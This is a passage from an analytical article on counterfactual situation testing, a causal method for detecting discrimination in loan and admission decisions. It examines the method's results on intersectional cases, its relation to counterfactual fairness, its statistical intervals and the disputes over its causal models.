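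The 2025 paper extends CST to people with more than one protected trait. A non-white woman might face multiple discrimination, both as a woman and as a non-white person, or intersectional discrimination, specifically as a non-white woman. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that the law could miss intersectional discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri, citing legal research from 2020, write that EU law recognises only multiple discrimination.

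To test for multiple discrimination, they ran CST once for race and once for sex and counted a woman only if both runs showed a gap. To test for intersectional discrimination, they combined race and sex into a single trait, refitted the equations, and ran CST once, with non-white women as the protected group and everyone else as the unprotected group.

At k = 15, they found 130 cases of intersectional discrimination, which included all 8 cases of multiple discrimination they found. They had expected the intersectional test to find no more cases than the test for multiple discrimination. They read the result as support for Crenshaw's concern and as the first evidence of its kind that the law should treat intersectional discrimination separately.

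In Alvarez and Ruggieri's breakdown, the women whom only the intersectional test flagged had an average refusal gap of 0.70 for race and 0.02 for sex. Race alone put most of them at a disadvantage under this rule, and the multiple count left them out because they had almost no gap for sex. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that race dominates, but the multiple count may be lower simply because requiring two gaps tends to produce fewer cases than requiring one, whatever happens to non-white women in particular.

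The two procedures also use different comparison groups. The intersectional test compares non-white women with everyone else, including white women and non-white men as well as white men. The published shares imply that about 92% of this comparison group is white, so the test is largely another comparison by race. The average gap rises from 0.70 to 0.92 when race and sex are combined, but this could reflect an added disadvantage for non-white women or the change of comparison group and equations.

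A more direct check would be to count how many of the 130 women the race test misses. A claimant does not have to prove both grounds, and the authors note that lawyers usually advise people in this position to rely on the stronger one. On these figures, most of the 130 could claim race discrimination alone.

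## How does it differ from counterfactual fairness, and what does a detected case prove?

Counterfactual situation testing (CST) builds on an older test called counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed in 2017. A bank is counterfactually fair to a woman if it would give her and her male counterfactual the same decision. To check this, an analyst needs a causal model and the bank's decision rule, but no neighbours. The formal condition is:

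P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected trait, a is the woman's actual group and a′ is the other group. X stands for her other attributes, U for the unobserved factors that affect her and Ŷ for the decision. The left side is the probability that she receives decision y as she is, and the right side is the probability that she would receive it after the analyst changes her group and recalculates the attributes it influences. When the bank applies a fixed cutoff and the model gives her a single counterfactual, each probability is 0 or 1, so the analyst compares two decisions.

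In the earlier loan example, the bank refused a woman with a score of 195,000 but would have approved her counterfactual, so it was not counterfactually fair to her. It was counterfactually fair to the woman with a salary of $35,000, because it would have refused her counterfactual too.

### From one pair to two neighbourhoods

CST compares the people most similar to the woman with the people most similar to her counterfactual. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that a single pair is not enough to support a discrimination claim, just as one toss is not enough to tell whether a coin is fair.

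Counterfactual situation testing (CST) has two versions. One counts only the k women in the control group and the k men in the test group. The other also counts the two central profiles, adding the complainant's own decision to the control group and her counterfactual's predicted decision to the test group, so each group has k + 1 members. The first version is comparable with the 2011 method, and the second with counterfactual fairness.

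Alvarez and Ruggieri sketch a proof that whether a decision is counterfactually fair does not determine whether CST flags it. Suppose the bank refuses a woman and would also refuse her counterfactual, so it is counterfactually fair to her. If her counterfactual is close to the cutoff, the bank may have refused all 15 women near her but only 10 of the 15 men near him. CST then flags her because the refusal gap is 0.33. Now suppose the bank refuses her but would approve her counterfactual, so it is not counterfactually fair to her. If it refused everyone else in both neighbourhoods, the gap between the neighbours is zero, and CST without the central profiles does not flag her.

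In the simulated loan data, counterfactual fairness flagged 376 women whom the bank refused but would have approved as men. CST at k = 15 flagged 288 women when it excluded the central profiles and 420 when it included them. The 420 include all the women in the other two groups.

| Version of CST | Flagged by both CST and counterfactual fairness | Flagged by CST only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without central profiles | 244 | 44 | 288 |
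| With central profiles | 376 | 44 | 420 |

The central profiles therefore add 132 women. For each of them, the bank refused equal numbers of people in the two neighbourhoods, so the central pair alone creates the gap, which is 1/16, or 0.0625, at k = 15. At k = 30 the gap would be only 1/31, or 0.032, so an analyst who tolerates gaps up to 0.05 would flag such a woman at k = 15 but not at k = 30. With that tolerance, CST with central profiles flagged 309 women at k = 30, so it must have missed at least 67 of the 376.

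Oddly, the bank would approve many counterfactuals while refusing the men nearest to them. The published averages suggest the matching is poor. For 272 women, the paper gives group averages with and without the central profiles, so we can recover those profiles by subtraction. The average counterfactual had a salary of about $103,400 and a balance of $30,860, but the 15 men chosen as his neighbours averaged $98,390 and $28,890. Their score under the bank's rule was almost 15,000 points lower. The control groups match much better, with average salaries within about $25 of the complainants'. The paper does not explain the difference. Because the men are worse off than the counterfactuals they stand in for, CST without central profiles probably misses some women whose counterfactuals are just above the cutoff.

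### The 44 women whom only CST flagged

Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the remaining 44 women as evidence that a bank can discriminate even when it is counterfactually fair. Their proof explains how this could happen to a woman the bank refuses, but the published figures imply that the bank approved all 44.

The average number of refusals in these women's test groups is 0.00. A single refusal across all 44 groups would have raised the average to 0.02, so there were none. The test groups include the women's counterfactuals, so the bank would have approved every counterfactual. Counterfactual fairness would therefore have flagged any of the 44 women the bank had refused.

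This inference holds only if the averages include the central profiles. They appear to, because the corresponding figure for the 376 women is 15.46 refusals per control group, which would be impossible if each group had only 15 people. The paper also lists five of the 44 women individually, and none has a refusal in her test group. It notes that the bank would approve the average profile in both groups, but does not state that every woman received her loan.

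These women were flagged because the bank refused about a third of the women most like them. The 2011 method would not have tested them, because it tests only people who were refused. If CST had the same requirement at k = 15, the version with central profiles would flag the same 376 women as counterfactual fairness. The 44 cases could still alert a regulator to a problem just below the cutoff, but counterfactual fairness already flags any refused neighbour whose own counterfactual would have been approved.

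The paper reports 272 statistically significant cases for CST with central profiles and 241 for counterfactual fairness, so 31 of the 44 approved women remain even when only significant cases are counted.

The law school data may differ, because the admission rule rejects nearly everyone and a rejected applicant's counterfactual is often rejected too. At k = 15, CST with central profiles flagged 286 non-white applicants, and counterfactual fairness flagged 231. For women, the figures were 99 and 56. The paper does not report how many of the additional applicants flagged by CST had been rejected.

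### What the confidence interval measures

Alvarez and Ruggieri present the confidence interval as CST's main addition to counterfactual fairness. For one woman, the bank refused all 16 people in the control group and 15 of the 16 in the test group. The gap between the two refusal rates is 0.06, with a two-sided interval from −0.06 to 0.18, so it is not significant. Of the 376 women flagged by counterfactual fairness, 135 have gaps that are not significant at k = 15 on the paper's one-sided test.

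If the causal model is right, the bank's rule establishes that it would have treated those women differently as men, regardless of the interval. The interval addresses whether people near the woman and people near her counterfactual show a similar difference. It takes the counterfactual as exact, so an error in the model could move the whole test group without widening the interval.

The Wald formula is also unreliable for groups this small. If the bank refuses everyone in one group and approves everyone in the other, the interval has no width. Another woman's interval in the paper, for example, runs from 1.00 to 1.00. Wilson scores, a standard alternative, would give an interval from about 0.73 to 1.00. Her gap is large under either method, but the choice matters more in closer cases. If the bank refused three of 16 women and none of 16 men, the gap would be significant at the 5% level under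 the one-sided Wald test. Yet if the three refusals were distributed at random among the 32 people, all three would go to women about 11% of the time.

As with the 2011 method, testing every woman in the data will produce some significant cases by chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri tighten the threshold when they test one person for both race and sex, but they don't adjust it for the number of people tested. Neighbouring women also share many comparators, so a few unusual decisions can produce a cluster of cases that looks like independent evidence.

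Even the idea of chance is hard to apply to this bank, which would give the same applicant the same answer every time. Alvarez and Ruggieri recognise that repeating a fixed decision reveals nothing new, and they use the interval to judge whether one person's case represents a wider pattern. But the analyst picks neighbours for their closeness to a particular profile rather than at random, so the 5% error rate has no clear meaning here.

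To compare the methods' accuracy, an analyst would need to know which women the bank refused because of the penalties. The researchers could have determined this, since they generated a separate penalty for each woman and could have removed it. The published averages imply that they instead added the same $15,796 to every woman's salary and the same $5,904 to her balance. The simulated salary penalties have a standard deviation of about $4,700, so the salary correction is too large for some women and too small for others. The paper does not compare the flagged women with those who would have received a loan without their own penalties.

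### Who decides on the causal model?

The loan results also depend on the claim that sex affects salary and account balance. If the bank persuaded the analyst to remove both links from the model, each woman's counterfactual would have her own salary and balance, and CST would become the 2011 method. The number of cases detected at k = 15 would fall from 288 to 55, although the bank's decisions would not have changed.

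Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that whether a causal model is correct is secondary as long as the parties agree on it. That might work for a regulator and a bank reviewing a lending policy together. In a lawsuit, the bank has a reason to reject any causal link that would increase the number of detected cases, and the claimant has the opposite incentive. Even if the parties agree on a model, its counterfactuals may be false.

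Some critics doubt that such a model makes sense. In a 2020 paper, *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to drawing sex as a separate cause with arrows leading to its effects. This assumes that an analyst can change one relationship and leave the others intact, but they argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If being a woman in a particular society partly consists of being steered into lower-paid work, an analyst cannot subtract the lower pay and treat what remains as the same person without her sex.

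Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart similarly argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that social categories such as race and gender often may not allow counterfactual manipulation. If so, the question of what a woman would have earned as a man may have no definite answer, however much data the analyst has.

Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that these critics overlook that a properly specified model changes the other attributes along with the protected trait. This answers Kohler-Hausmann's complaint about comparing people who differ only in race or sex. It does not answer her objection to treating sex as a separate cause, because CST still needs an arrow from sex to salary and a personal remainder that stays the same when sex changes.

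The control group is also a problem, because CST assumes that women with similar files have faced the same obstacles. Two women with the same salary may have faced very different ones, as the random penalties in the loan simulation illustrate.

Álvarez, who co-authored CST, has since studied what happens when analysts hold different causal models. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) compares two models of the German credit data that differ only in whether gender has a direct effect on credit risk. Each model predicted the risk of 300 applicants and approved those with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk. The decisions differed for 65 applicants, or 21.7%. The model with the direct effect approved 24% of women and 83% of men, while the model without it approved 44% of women and 61% of men.

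The two models ranked applicants by risk almost equally poorly (they scored 0.563 and 0.555, where guessing scores 0.5), so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. The disagreements are between the models' own loan decisions, not CST verdicts, and the gender labels in this dataset are unreliable. The experiment still suggests that an analyst using CST should report results under several plausible models, which Alvarez and Ruggieri leave to future work.

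### What a detected case is evidence of

CST can look circular. The analyst assumes that sex has lowered women's salaries, applies that assumption to a bank that bases loan decisions on salary, and finds that the bank disadvantages women. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that testing for indirect discrimination this way can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

The result is not completely fixed in advance. If sex has a small effect, or the rule gives little weight to the affected attributes, the assumed disadvantage may change the outcome for only a few people. Even in the loan data, the 376 women flagged by counterfactual fairness are only about 36% of the women the bank refused. According to the model, the bank would have refused the rest even if they had been men. The test can therefore identify whose outcome depends on the assumed disadvantage, but evidence that the disadvantage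 exists has to come from elsewhere, such as research on pay.

Alvarez and Ruggieri's main defence is that a detected case is only prima facie evidence. They accept that the bank might still justify its use of salary and balance, since lending to people who cannot repay could harm both the bank and the borrowers. They consider the test useful even if the claim fails, because it draws attention to the unequal effects of criteria that look neutral.

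In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri explain that EU law does not in principle allow a decision-maker to justify direct discrimination. A decision-maker can justify indirect discrimination, the kind CST was designed to detect, by showing a legitimate aim and a proportionate way of pursuing it. A court has to assess proportionality case by case, without a general formula.

Their position on the comparator has also become more cautious. The 2025 paper describes the adjusted comparison as clearly preferable if race and sex are social constructs. *Mutatis Mutandis* (*Computational Intelligence*, 2026) presents it as an alternative and does not call either comparison wrong or better. Alvarez and Ruggieri now say they partly agree with Kohler-Hausmann, but that an all-else-equal comparison may be the only practical option in many cases. They also accept that every definition of similarity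 involves a value judgement, so no testing tool can claim to be unbiased.

Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest choosing the comparison based on the information used in the decision. When American orchestras began holding auditions behind screens, the judges could still hear how well a musician played. Playing quality should not depend on gender, so an all-else-equal comparison may be enough. But when the name is removed from a CV, the employer can still see the applicant's school and extracurricular activities, which may reflect race or gender. An employer could defend these as signs of ability, but Alvarez and Ruggieri think an adjusted comparison may suit such a case better.

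Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote in their 2023 paper that neither CST nor any other analytical tool can prove discrimination, although CST can supply evidence for or against a claim. Two years later, they noted that causal fairness methods had yet to be used outside academic research, so it remains unclear whether a court would accept a comparison based on a modelled counterfactual.
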